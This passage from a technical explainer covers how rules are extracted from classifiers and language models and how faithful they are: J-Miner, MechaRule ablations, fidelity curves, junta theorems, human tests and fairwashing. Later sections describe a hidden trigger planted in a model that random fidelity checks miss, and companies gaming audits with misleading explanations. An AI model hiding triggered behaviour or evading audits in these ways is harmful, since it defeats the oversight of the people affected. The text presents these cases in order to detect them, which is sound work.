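The 16 highest-ranked predicates go into two kinds of rule. For the Boolean rule, J-Miner searches formulas with at most five literals, joined by AND and OR, and takes the one that agrees with the classifier most often. The other rule is a weighted score,

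z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

where each c is 1 if the predicate is true and 0 if it is false. The rule answers "yes" if z is above 0. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, sets the weights so that the answers match the classifier's. In the "soooo bad" example, "amazing" raises the score, "bad" and "worse" lower it by more, and the total is −2.3. The Boolean rule also gives a negative verdict, because it requires "bad" and "worse" to be absent.

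The table gives the fidelity on unseen texts, in per cent. For comparison, it includes a constant answer and a weighted score built from 16 words that appear in the text itself:

| Task | Constant answer | 16 words in the text | One internal variable | Boolean rule | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0 | 92.3 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| Formal or informal | 51.5 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
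| Toxic comments | 57.2 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Film reviews | 52.2 | 69.8 | 76.0 | 83.3 | 89.5 |
| Sentiment of short posts | 56.2 | 62.3 | 69.8 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 54.8 | 66.3 | 58.3 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 53.7 | 71.7 | 76.7 | 86.0 | 88.8 |

Most of the rise from 76.7% to 88.8% comes from the first few variables. Four variables give a mean of 85.0%, and 64 give 91.3%. The five-literal Boolean rule is on average less than three points below the 16-variable score and is much easier to read. The results are good except on sarcasm, where the Boolean rule disagrees with the classifier on almost a third of headlines and is only three points better than the score built from words in the text.

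Gao and colleagues obtained similar results with five other language models on four of the tasks, with fidelities between 77.3% and 94.2% for the 16-variable scores. They also tried other ways of reading the hidden states. Leaving out the matrix J gave a slightly higher mean fidelity on the four tasks (90.8% instead of 89.9%), but it made the rules harder to read, because only 24 of the 64 selected predicates then had complete English words as names, down from 63 with the lens.

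The predicates may be early signs of the verdict rather than reasons for it. J-Miner excludes "positive" and "negative" from the sentiment task but keeps "happy", "bad" and "worse", which mean nearly the same, so a rule built from them may nearly repeat the classifier's answer. Gao and colleagues have some evidence against this. On three tasks, predicates from layer 14 alone gave fidelities of 83% to 89%, although the hidden state from which the model produces its answer matched the final verdict only 55% to 60% of the time at that layer. But the hidden states for the text may contain a provisional verdict before it reaches the position where the model produces its answer.

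Ranking by contrast between classes has a related weakness. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined internal features selected for being more active in texts with reasoning than in other texts, and found that many tracked wording typical of reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. J-Miner's gap could also favour such cues.

### Agreement on the classifier's mistakes

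If a classifier is usually right, any rule that solves the task well will agree with it on most texts. The texts the classifier gets wrong are more informative, because on those texts a rule that copies the classifier should give different answers from a rule that solves the task.

The six classifiers made 281 mistakes on 3,300 test texts. The 16-variable score gave the same wrong answer in 186 of those cases, or 66.2%, so an auditor who relied on it would miss about a third of the mistakes. It agreed with the classifiers on about 90% of the texts they got right, as calculated from the published figures.

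Gao and colleagues then kept the same 16 variables but refitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's answers. The new score reproduced 179 of the classifier's 281 mistakes (63.7%), only seven fewer than the original score, and its overall fidelity was 88.7%, compared with 88.8% before. The original weights could just as well describe how to solve the task, so the score's fidelity does little to show that they describe how the classifier weighs evidence.

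Most of the agreement on mistakes must instead come from the variables. If the hidden states register "hate" in a harmless comment, a score with any sensible weights will tend to classify the comment as toxic. The score built from words in the text, without using the hidden states, repeated only 50.9% of the mistakes.

The refitted score is not a fully independent comparison, because J-Miner chose its variables using the classifier's predictions. Choosing them from the true labels as well would show how much this matters. The difference might be small, since the classifiers are right on 86% to 98% of texts and the two rankings would probably be similar.

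### Deleting words and guessing the variables

For a more direct test, Gao and colleagues took the true predicate that contributed most to each text's score and deleted the words at which the lens had detected it. If the predicate had pushed the score towards "toxic", the classifier should then lean less towards "toxic". They compared this with deleting the same number of random words from the same text.

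The classifier's output moved in the predicted direction 61% of the time on average, compared with 48% for random deletions. The difference ranged from 7 percentage points for sarcasm to 21 for toxicity. In one comment, the lens had detected "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting both changed the classifier's label from toxic to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

This shows that the lens tends to find words that matter to the classifier, but not that the classifier uses the predicate "hate", because deleting words can change everything else the model computes from them. In the example, three other predicates in the rule also became false. The prediction was wrong for almost four texts in ten, and the test covered only the 63% of texts that met its conditions, such as having a true predicate to test.

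Another experiment shows that a rule can have high fidelity even when some of its variables are wrong. Gao and colleagues trained a separate, much smaller network to guess the 16 variables from the text alone, then used its guesses in the same weighted score. It got all 16 right for only 18% of texts, yet mean fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. They also trained a second version to match the classifier's decision as well as the variables. Its guesses were slightly less accurate, but mean fidelity rose to 93.3%.

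The wrong guesses helped because, when they changed a text's score, they usually moved it towards the classifier's verdict (86% of the time in the first version and 91% in the second). The small network had partly learned to predict the verdict, and the values it gave the variables reflected that prediction. A rule can therefore predict a model's output better from wrong information about the model's internal state than from correct information.

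### Removing neurons with MechaRule

Changing part of a network gives stronger evidence that the part matters. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) present MechaRule, a program that looks for neurons whose removal changes a model's behaviour, then learns a rule for when the change occurs. They tested it on arithmetic problems such as "12 + 45 =", with numbers from 0 to 299.

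In this study, a neuron is one of the numbers that a layer adds to the hidden state, and removing it means replacing that number with its average value while the model writes its answer. The program works in three stages:

1. A language model compares problems that the tested model got right and wrong, and proposes predicates such as "the first number is divisible by 3". A rule learner combines them into rules that predict when the model is right.
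2. The program uses each rule to divide the problems into two groups, then looks for neurons whose removal could change at least 20% of the answers in either group. It removes many neurons together, discards the whole set if the effect is too small, and otherwise splits the set in half and continues. Dorfman's pooled blood tests used the same idea.
3. For each neuron it locates, the program learns a new rule that predicts which answers will change when that neuron is removed.

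The last rule plays the same role as "c AND NOT (a AND b)" in the loan network. Sovrano and colleagues measured its quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. They counted a rule as good if it scored at least 0.70 on problems the program had not used to learn it.

| Model | Problems solved | Neurons located | Neurons with a good rule |
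|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 (84%) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 (37%) |

About half of the located neurons therefore received a good rule. When three runs on a second task are included, the share falls to 399 out of 1,749, or 23%. Removing one of the remaining neurons still has an effect, but no short formula over the available predicates predicts that effect well.

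The 84% for Qwen2-7B may be too favourable. When Sovrano and colleagues fitted and scored the rules on all the eligible problems, only 41 of the 135 neurons had a good rule. Rules usually score better on the data used to fit them, so the unseen problems may have been unusually easy to predict. The result also depends on what replaces the removed activation. The program found rules of any quality for 50 neurons instead of 135 when the replacement values had occurred on real problems.

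The paper reports that the located neurons account for 100% of the correct answers in all three models. That is, for every correct answer, removing just one of these neurons can be enough to make it wrong. This is easy to achieve with so many neurons. If removing each of 135 neurons made a random tenth of the answers wrong, practically every answer would be wrong after at least one of the removals. For GPT-J, the figure also covers only the 2% of problems that the model can solve.

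For 72.8% of Qwen2-7B's wrong answers, at least one of the 135 single-neuron removals corrected the answer. This is not yet a way to repair the model, because someone would have to know which neuron to remove for each problem.

To test whether the starting rules matter, Sovrano and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong labels before learning the rules. Across both tasks, this reduced the number of neurons with good final rules from 399 to 124. When they instead grouped the problems by the similarity of their hidden states, without a starting rule, they found 342 such neurons. Real starting rules therefore did much better than false ones but only moderately better than none, which is modest evidence that a rule about the model's outputs leads to the neurons behind them.

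The faster search also misses some neurons. Sovrano and colleagues checked it for one of Qwen2-7B's starting rules by removing every candidate neuron one at a time. With 2% of the work, the faster search had found 120 of the 160 neurons whose removal spoils correct answers, including all 48 with the strongest effects. But it had found only 11 of the 168 whose removal corrects wrong answers, probably because removing a large set of neurons damages the calculation too much for the benefit of removing any one of them to show.

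### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

A formula can match a neuron perfectly even if the neuron has no effect on the output. In the loan network, the guarantor neuron would still match c if no later layer used it. Removing the neuron would show this, because no decision would change.

But removal can miss a neuron that matters if something else can produce the same effect, just as word deletion missed words that mattered in Delaunay's tests of OR rules. Switching off the guarantor neuron doesn't change the decision for an applicant who also has a high income and low debt. Matching the neuron's activity to c shows that it did respond to the guarantor, and removing several neurons together could then show that it serves as a backup.

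Sovrano and colleagues say their results are evidence that the neurons are necessary but do not prove that they are sufficient. To test sufficiency in the loan network, an explainer would switch the guarantor neuron on for applicants who have no guarantor and would otherwise be refused. If the network then approves them, the neuron's activity is enough to produce approval.

Predicting outputs requires the least access to the network and gives the weakest evidence about its internal workings, as the experiment with guessed variables shows. A stronger test of J-Miner's rules would keep the text fixed and change the hidden states until "hate" dropped out of the top three words. The classifier's output should then move in the direction the rule's weight for "hate" predicts.

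Even methods that estimate the effect of removing a neuron can identify the wrong layers. MechaRule uses a fast gradient-based estimate to choose which neurons to test. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, 37 of the 50 neurons with the highest estimates were in layer 27, and none were in layers 3 or 4. But when Sovrano and colleagues removed neurons, 42 of the 50 with the strongest effects were in layers 3 and 4.

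## How faithful a short formula can be

A short formula usually disagrees with the model on some inputs, and a longer one can disagree on fewer. The trade-off curve gives the highest fidelity a formula can reach with at most k relevant variables, or within a given size. It never falls as the limit rises, because shorter formulas are still allowed.

For any k predicates, the best formula gives each group of matching inputs the model's most common output. To find the best fidelity for k variables, the explainer tries every set of k predicates and keeps the best result. For the loan model, (a AND b) OR c, the curve is:

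| Variables allowed | Best fidelity, all inputs equally likely | Best fidelity, c true for 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 72% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 76% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 97% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

When all inputs are equally likely, adding a second variable doesn't help, but adding a third gains 12.5 percentage points. An explainer who stops adding variables as soon as one doesn't help would report c and never find the rule. If only 4% of applicants have a guarantor, the second variable provides most of the gain.

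### Sparse functions, parity and majority votes

Even when all inputs are equally likely, the shape of the curve depends on the model. The next table compares three models with a vocabulary of 101 predicates. One depends on only five of the predicates, one computes the parity of all 101, and one takes their majority vote.

| Variables allowed | Five relevant predicates | Parity | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
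| 1 | depends on the function | 50% | 54% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 51 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 91 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 101 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By definition, a formula with k variables can match a k-sparse model with 100% fidelity. For parity, fidelity stays at 50% until the formula includes every variable. If the formula omits a variable, flipping that variable changes the parity but not the formula's output, so the formula matches the parity for exactly one of the two inputs.

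For the majority vote, the best formula with k variables takes the majority among k of the votes. When n is large, it agrees with the full vote of n on about this share of inputs:

1/2 + arcsin(√(k/n))/π

This follows from counting each vote as +1 or −1. The sum of k votes and the sum of all n votes have a correlation of √(k/n), and both sums are close to normally distributed. Two normal quantities with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is Sheppard's formula, which O'Donnell (2012) covers in the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*.

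For five of 101 votes, the approximation gives an accuracy of 57.1%, and an exact count gives 57.5%. Half the votes give 75%, and reaching 90% takes about nine tenths of them. Accuracy may follow a similar curve for a model that adds up many weak pieces of evidence. If so, a formula over a handful of the model's predicates will explain it poorly, however carefully the explainer chooses them.

The curve changes if the limit is on size. A counting operator can express the majority vote exactly, as "at least 51 of these 101", although the reader may still have to check all 101 predicates. A DNF for the same vote needs about 2 × 10²⁹ ANDs, one for every set of 51 predicates.

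### Friedgut's junta theorem

In 1998 Ehud Friedgut proved that any function with a low total influence can be closely approximated using a limited number of its variables. A predicate's influence is the chance that changing it changes the output, and the total influence, I, is the sum over all predicates. The total is also the average number of predicates that could each reverse a decision on their own. For the loan model, I is 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25. For the parity of 101 predicates it is 101, and for their majority vote it is about 8.

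Keller and Lifshitz (2017) restate the theorem in *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's*. For any error ε, some function of at most 2^(O(I/ε)) variables agrees with the model on all but a fraction ε of inputs, where O(I/ε) means at most a constant times I/ε.

The theorem's bound on the number of variables is encouraging because it does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. For example, a decision tree with at most ten tests on any path has a total influence of at most ten, since changing a predicate that the tree did not test cannot change the output. The tree may use up to 1,023 different predicates. The bound is the same whether the vocabulary contains a thousand predicates or a million.

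An explainer can also estimate the total influence I with queries. It takes random inputs, changes one random predicate in each, and multiplies the share of outputs that change by the number of predicates in the vocabulary. With 576 predicates, 10,000 such tests estimate a total influence of 3 to within about 0.8.

The difficulty is the constant in the exponent. If I is 3 and ε is 0.1, then I/ε is 30. A constant of one half would allow about 33,000 variables, and a constant of two about 10¹⁸. *Edge-isoperimetric inequalities and influences* gives an explicit version, with roughly I × e^(I/2ε) variables for a mean squared error of ε. In this example that is almost 10 million variables, so the bound guarantees nothing for a vocabulary of 576.

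No better bound is possible for Boolean functions in general. According to *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009), Friedgut constructed functions that need at least 2^(cI/ε) variables, for some constant c > 0. A low total influence can be spread over many variables. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) gives the example of "tribes", an OR of equally long ANDs that share no predicates, whose total influence grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. It also notes that the size of a truth table over the variables that remain in Friedgut's theorem is doubly exponential in I/ε, so even a function of few variables may have no short formula.

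Models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold are easier to approximate. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* proves that the number of variables needed is at most I² times a polynomial in 1/ε, and that the approximation can itself be a weighted sum with a threshold. This agrees with the calculation above for the majority vote. Each vote has an influence of order 1/√n, as *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) notes, so I² grows in proportion to n, and the formula needs a fixed share of the votes for a given error.

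Measuring error over all inputs is too lenient for a model that accepts few of them, since a formula that rejects every input scores well. Keller and Lifshitz require the number of errors to be at most ε times the number of inputs the model accepts. If the model accepts a share μ of all inputs, its total influence is at least 2μ log₂(1/μ), and a single AND has exactly this influence. They prove that if the total influence is at most 2μ(log₂(1/μ) + M), then some DNF with 2^(2^(O(M/ε))) ANDs meets this error limit. A model that accepts few inputs and has close to the minimum influence therefore has an accurate DNF whose size does not depend on the vocabulary. But that size grows extremely fast with M, and they show that this growth is unavoidable.

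### Limits on short and perfect explanations

Friedgut's theorem covers explanations that are nearly right, and two recent papers cover when a short explanation can be perfect. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the same function, and defines a curve that gives the lowest possible error for each complexity limit.

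The paper's central result, the complexity gap theorem, is that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. If the explanation agreed with the model everywhere, its program would also compute the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation. The theorem does not guarantee more than one wrong input. With 20 predicates, an explanation that is wrong on one input has a fidelity above 99.9999%.

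Rao finds a much larger minimum error for functions chosen at random. A function of 20 predicates has a truth table of about a million bits. Each program matches only a tiny fraction of all such functions on at least three quarters of the inputs, and there are so few short programs that even together they match only a small fraction. Almost every function therefore disagrees with every short explanation on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao states this for explanations nearly as long as the truth table, but the counting argument works only up to about 18% of that length. That limit is 189,000 bits here, which is still far longer than any formula a person would read.

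Choosing the best variables does not help much with a random function either. Even a formula that uses the best ten of the function's 20 predicates agrees with the function on only about 51% of inputs. But trained models are not random functions, so their curves have to be measured.

Rao also presents a law of diminishing returns, by which each extra bit beyond some point reduces the error by no more than the bit before. This is trivially true, because once the explanation can be as complex as the model, the error is zero and cannot fall further. Before that point, the error can stay flat and then drop suddenly.

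Also, a function with a short program does not always have a readable formula. Parity takes one line of code, so it is simple by Rao's measure, but its DNF is enormous.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the trade-off. They measure it by log-perplexity, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right output. It is low for a good model. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every output to any precision. Apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term, they prove that, on average,

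log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right output, given the input

This is because a completely faithful explanation lets a computer work out the model's probabilities. As in file compression, the computer can then use those probabilities to encode the right output in about as many bits as its log-perplexity. The explanation and the code together are enough to produce the output, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest program that produces it.

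Suppose the right answer to a typical prompt has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's log-perplexity is 4,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that prompt then needs about 6,000 bits, or 850 characters of plain English. If the log-perplexity were close to 10,000 bits, the inequality would allow a very short explanation. Suzuki and Wang reply that the two quantities are not close in general, but they accept that nobody can compute the complexity in practice.

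For a yes-or-no classifier, the inequality sets no useful limit. A program needs only about one bit to state the right answer, so the right-hand side is at most a small constant. The result matters for models with long outputs, such as text or images.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people who design rules for AI should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people understand and negligible error. Both conclusions are sound if explanations must be perfect. But neither the gap theorem nor the inequality rules out a short formula that is right on 99% of inputs, and Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work.

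An explanation can match a model perfectly if it is allowed to be long. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a model made of many decision trees into the smallest single tree with exactly the same outputs. That tree may still be far too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree matches the original model exactly is NP-hard.

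### Measured curves

Researchers have measured parts of the curve for trained models, and it often flattens early. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains an image classifier's decisions about one class at a time, such as whether an image shows a school bus. The method first learns a set of image components, such as yellow panels, rows of windows or wheels. Each predicate is true if one component covers at least a fixed share of the image. Each true predicate adds points, and the scorecard's output is "yes" if the total is high enough.

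On the school-bus card, three components are worth four points each, three are worth two points each, and a "yes" requires at least five points. This is equivalent to the Boolean formula (at least one four-point component AND at least one other component) OR all three two-point components. One school bus scored 14 points, while an ambulance scored only two, for its wheels.

The table shows the cards' fidelity in per cent, averaged over the two answers. For comparison, it includes decision trees that use the same components:

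| Conditions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card, three main classes | 96.0 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Card, 20 random classes | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Tree, 20 random classes | 97.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.6 |

Each condition after the second adds little. A small neural network that combines the same components with no length limit reaches 99.3% on the main classes and 98.9% on the random ones, so the cards lose at most half a percentage point by being short.

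One condition can do so well partly because Tredowicz and colleagues learn the components from the classifier's own internal data and decisions. The test images were also mostly easy, since nearly all the images the classifier rejected were random photographs, which look nothing like a school bus or a beagle.

On images from the five most similar classes, fidelity fell to 80.3% for the random classes and 57.8% for beagles. The beagle card counts parts that other hounds also have, and it has no items that subtract points. A tree with six tests can require a component to be absent, and it scored 84.1% and 73.7% respectively on these images, although it did slightly worse than the card on the ordinary test. A curve measured on easy images can therefore be flat for reasons that have little to do with the model's simplicity, and it may make the wrong kind of formula look better.

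The level at which the curve flattens also varies. Tredowicz and colleagues explained four models for detecting heart defects in ultrasound videos of newborns. Cards with seven or eight components, some of which subtracted points, had an average fidelity of 88.8%. The unrestricted network reached only 90.3% with the same components, so longer formulas would have helped very little, though better components might have helped more.

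Other results are consistent with this. J-Miner's rules for language models gained most of their fidelity from the first few variables. State and colleagues fitted a decision tree with at most three tests per path to imitate a many-tree model that predicts whether someone has a high income. The small tree agreed with the model on 92.1% of unseen cases. They note that deeper trees would agree more often but give longer rules. Cavalcante and Rocha needed only six rules for a perfect match on an artificial network built from a few repeated patterns, far fewer than they needed for any of their document networks.

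Some curves do not flatten after a few conditions. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that predict internal features of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They studied its attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text. A typical rule is that a feature is active if the current word is "then" and "If" appeared earlier. The full description of a feature is an OR of such pairs, which makes it a DNF.

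A single pair explains most of the behaviour of the "If … then" feature, but most features need around 100 pairs for a good description. Features in higher layers need more pairs, and the rules predict them less well. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the way they split the model's activity into features may partly explain this. Their test was fairly easy, because it compared each feature's 100 strongest activations with 100 random texts in which the feature was inactive.

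The form of the rules also makes them longer. Friedman and colleagues found that over a quarter of first-layer features can be suppressed by an earlier word, which an OR of pairs without NOT cannot express. They also found a few features that depend on whether one pattern occurs more often than another, and a DNF needs many ANDs to describe such a comparison.

Simplification can also fail because of the predicates, as Jaakkola and colleagues found with median cuts. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with an equation that predicts loan defaults from 42 features and simplified it in steps. They measured how well each version ranked the applicants in the same order as the full equation, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

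| Version of the loan model | Agreement with the full equation | Predictive performance |
|---|---|---|
| Full equation, 42 features | 1.00 | 0.886 |
| Equation with about seven features | 0.85 | 0.885 |
| The same, keeping only each feature's direction | 0.57 | 0.642 |
| Scorecard of yes-or-no conditions | 0.21 | 0.329 |
| Count of true conditions | 0.20 | 0.300 |

Predictive performance is the area under the precision–recall curve, and random guessing would score about 0.10 here. Removing 35 features had almost no effect, but turning the remaining seven into true-or-false statements removed most of the fidelity. Lumadjeng and colleagues set all the cuts at the median and deliberately did not tune them, so a better scorecard may exist. On a fraud data set in which two features dominate, the scorecard kept an agreement of 0.67. When fidelity is low, it is therefore worth checking whether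 finer cuts help before adding more variables.

### How short is short enough for people

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied how people learn Boolean rules. They asked people to sort eight objects into two groups of four and told them after each attempt whether they were right. The objects differed in three features with two values each, such as colour, shape and size. Rules that used one feature were the easiest to learn, parity of two features was harder, and parity of all three was the hardest. The shortest formulas for these rules have one, four and ten literals respectively. In 2000 Jacob Feldman found, with a larger set of rules, that difficulty increased with the length of the shortest formula.

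Those participants had to discover a rule from examples, whereas the reader of an explanation is given the rule and has to apply it. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people four versions of their loan model, which used seven features, and their fraud model, which used four. For every version, 92% to 100% correctly identified how one stated condition affected the prediction. They rated all three simplified versions as easier to understand than the shortened equation.

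The participants did not agree on which version they would use. In 57% of cases, people who worked in finance or risk chose the rule that keeps only each feature's direction, and in 29% they chose a scorecard or count. AI researchers chose a scorecard or count in 72% of cases. The participants did not know how well any version performed, and they did not have to apply a whole rule to a new case.

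Tredowicz and colleagues set that harder task. They gave 30 people scorecards for three image classifiers, each with five or six components, and six solved examples per card. The participants then predicted each classifier's answer for eight new photographs. They had no time limit and could look back at the card, but nobody told them what kind of object each classifier was meant to detect.

Someone who applied the cards perfectly would have matched the classifiers on 87.5% of the photographs, and guessing would have matched them on 50%. The participants averaged 60.4%:

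| Photographs | Participants who matched the classifier |
|---|---|
| The target class | 79.3% |
| Look-alikes that the classifier accepts | 63.3% |
| Look-alikes that both the card and the classifier reject | 53.3% |
| Other objects of the same kind, which both reject | 45.6% |
| Look-alikes that the card wrongly accepts | 30.0% |

The cards' own errors lowered scores by 12.5 percentage points on these photographs, and participants' difficulty in applying the cards lowered them by another 27. The photographs were harder than a random sample because they included many look-alikes. Participants also said "yes" to 65% of the photographs, when the correct share was half. Their confidence did not reliably predict how well they did, so asking readers whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them.

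The difficulty of judging each condition may have been a bigger problem than the length of the cards. Koriche and Bounia cite an estimate that people can handle four or five interacting variables, and the cards had only slightly more, with five or six conditions. But conditions such as "this component covers at least 0.64% of the image" are very hard to judge by eye. A formula of the same length about income and debt could be much easier to apply.

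When conditions are hard to judge, the best formula for a reader may be shorter than the most faithful one. On the three main classes, going from two conditions to six raised the cards' fidelity by 0.8 percentage points. If a reader misjudges each condition 5% of the time, the same change raises the chance of at least one mistake from 10% to 26%. Not every mistake changes the answer, but a few that do are enough to cancel out the 0.8-point gain.

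## What a high-fidelity formula leaves unshown

Someone can apply a formula correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from its fidelity. Fidelity is the formula's agreement with the model, averaged over inputs. It does not show where the two disagree, whether a different formula would have scored as well, or whether the model uses the variables in the formula.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose someone with access to the lender's code adds a hidden trigger to the loan model (a AND b) OR c, so that the model reverses its decision when 20 other predicates are all true. If all inputs are equally likely, this happens on one input in 1,048,576 (2²⁰). The formula (a AND b) OR c leaves out the trigger and still has a fidelity above 99.9999%.

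By the same calculation as in the search for relevant variables, a 99% chance of seeing the trigger at least once takes

m = 2²⁰ × ln 100 ≈ 4.8 million queries

A trigger with 30 predicates would take about 4.9 billion queries. A classifier that answers 1,000 queries a second can answer 4.8 million in 80 minutes. The route planner that Jha and colleagues tested took about 2.6 seconds per run, so it would need almost five months to answer the same 4.8 million.

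Suppose a formula agrees with the model on all n random inputs tested. If the two disagreed on a share ε of all inputs, the chance of this result would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). That bound falls to 5% when εn is ln 20, or about 3. We can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the formula and the model disagree on at most about 3/n of all inputs. A thousand agreements give a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million requires three million agreements.

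This limit applies only to inputs from the distribution that the explainer sampled, and only if the explainer measured fidelity on inputs it had not used to fit the formula. It does not protect against deliberately chosen inputs. An insider who knows the trigger can fill in an application that meets all 20 conditions, however rare such applications are.

Random sampling is also the slowest way to look for a trigger. If the explainer can write the model in logic, a solver can search for an input on which the model and the formula differ, or prove that there is none. If the explainer can only query the model, one known case is enough to uncover the whole trigger. For example, if the lender's files contain an approval that the formula cannot account for, the explainer can change that application's predicates one at a time and rerun the model after each change. With 576 predicates, this takes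 one query each and exposes all 20 conditions, because changing any one of them switches the trigger off. It also identifies any of a, b and c that is decisive for that applicant. A file of complaints may therefore be more useful than millions of random tests, because it may contain such a case.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the model stays the same after the test. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate what a company can do if it may change its model afterwards, as long as the new model gives the same answers on the inputs the auditor checked. Suppose a model approves half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women, and the auditor checks 200 of these people. To favour men as much as possible, the company would have to approve the 500 refused men and refuse the 500 approved women. Even if the auditor chose the 200 people as well as possible, the audit prevents only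 200 of these 1,000 changes. The company can make the other 800 and approve 90% of the men and 10% of the women. A formula that perfectly matched the audited model would then no longer describe the model in use.

This is a worst case, in which the company's new model can give any pattern of answers. The company could change less when Verma and colleagues limited it to logistic regression or a neural network. Larger audits further reduced the possible manipulation but did not eliminate it.

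### Different formulae that fit equally well

Suppose the lender's records include another predicate, p, "holds a premium credit card", which matches a, "income is above the median", for 99% of applicants. The formulas (a AND b) OR c and (p AND b) OR c then differ only for applicants who have low debt and no guarantor, and for whom a and p differ. If these facts are independent, half of applicants have low debt and 4% have a guarantor, this describes about one applicant in 200. A file of 300 past decisions has a 24% chance of containing no such applicant. Both formulas then fit every record, and a search program may choose between them by something as arbitrary as column order. That choice determines whether the applicant is told that income matters or that a credit card does.

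Formulas can differ more when none of them is perfect. Two formulas that each have 95% fidelity can disagree on up to 10% of inputs, because one of them must be wrong wherever they differ.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, and a Rashomon set is the set of all models nearly as good as the best one. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) computes such a set exactly for rule lists, which are series of if-then rules applied in order, ending with a default answer. The task was to predict who would reoffend within two years, using COMPAS, a collection of American criminal records. With 64 possible conditions and at most three rules per list, the program took 18 minutes to find 23,354 lists whose error on 6,489 people was within 15 percentage points of the best list's. An earlier method had found only 40 lists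 when it reached its 100-minute limit.

The number 23,354 exaggerates the problem, because only about 33,000 lists were possible and a list that always answers "no" is just ten points worse than the best. The results for lists within one point of the best are more informative. One of these lists gave 11% of people a different prediction from the best list, and 29% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one of them.

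Two of the lists show how different the stated reasons can be:

- Predict reoffending for someone with a juvenile felony whose current charge is a felony, or for someone with no juvenile misdemeanours and more than three prior offences.
- Predict reoffending for a man with any juvenile crime, or for someone aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences.

The first list is 62.5% accurate and the second 60.9%, and their predictions differ for 32.5% of people. A long record counts against a defendant in the first list, while an empty record counts against a young defendant in the second.

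These lists predict recorded outcomes, and even the best is wrong about 35% of the time, so many different lists could be about equally accurate. Formulas that approximate a model's decisions usually have much lower error rates. Two formulas that each match the model on 98% of inputs can disagree with each other on at most 4%, but they may still use entirely different variables.

An explainer who can query the model can choose between the two loan formulas by testing an input on which they disagree, such as an applicant with a high income, low debt, no guarantor and no premium card. If the model approves the applicant, the formula with the card is wrong. An explainer who has only records can list all the near-best formulas and report which variables appear in every one. A variable that appears in only some of them may be a substitute for another.

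### Formulae chosen to mislead

If many formulas fit about equally well, a company can pick the one that makes its model look best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name and wrote a program, LaundryML, to show that it works. The program looks for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × gap + λ × length

The gap is the difference between two groups in how often they receive a positive prediction. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair and less on matching the model.

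They tested it on two random forests, which are models made of many decision trees. One used American census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the other used criminal records from Florida to predict who would reoffend. From the lists that at least halved the model's gap, they took the one with the highest fidelity:

| Task | Groups | Model's gap | Rule list's gap | Fidelity |
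|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | men and women | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | racial groups | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second for the income model but last for the rule list. For reoffending, race fell from fifth place for the model to thirteenth for the rule list. Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. The program examined 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable income prediction and for whom the model showed a gap among similar people. For each woman, it found a rule list that gave the same prediction and showed no gap among those people.

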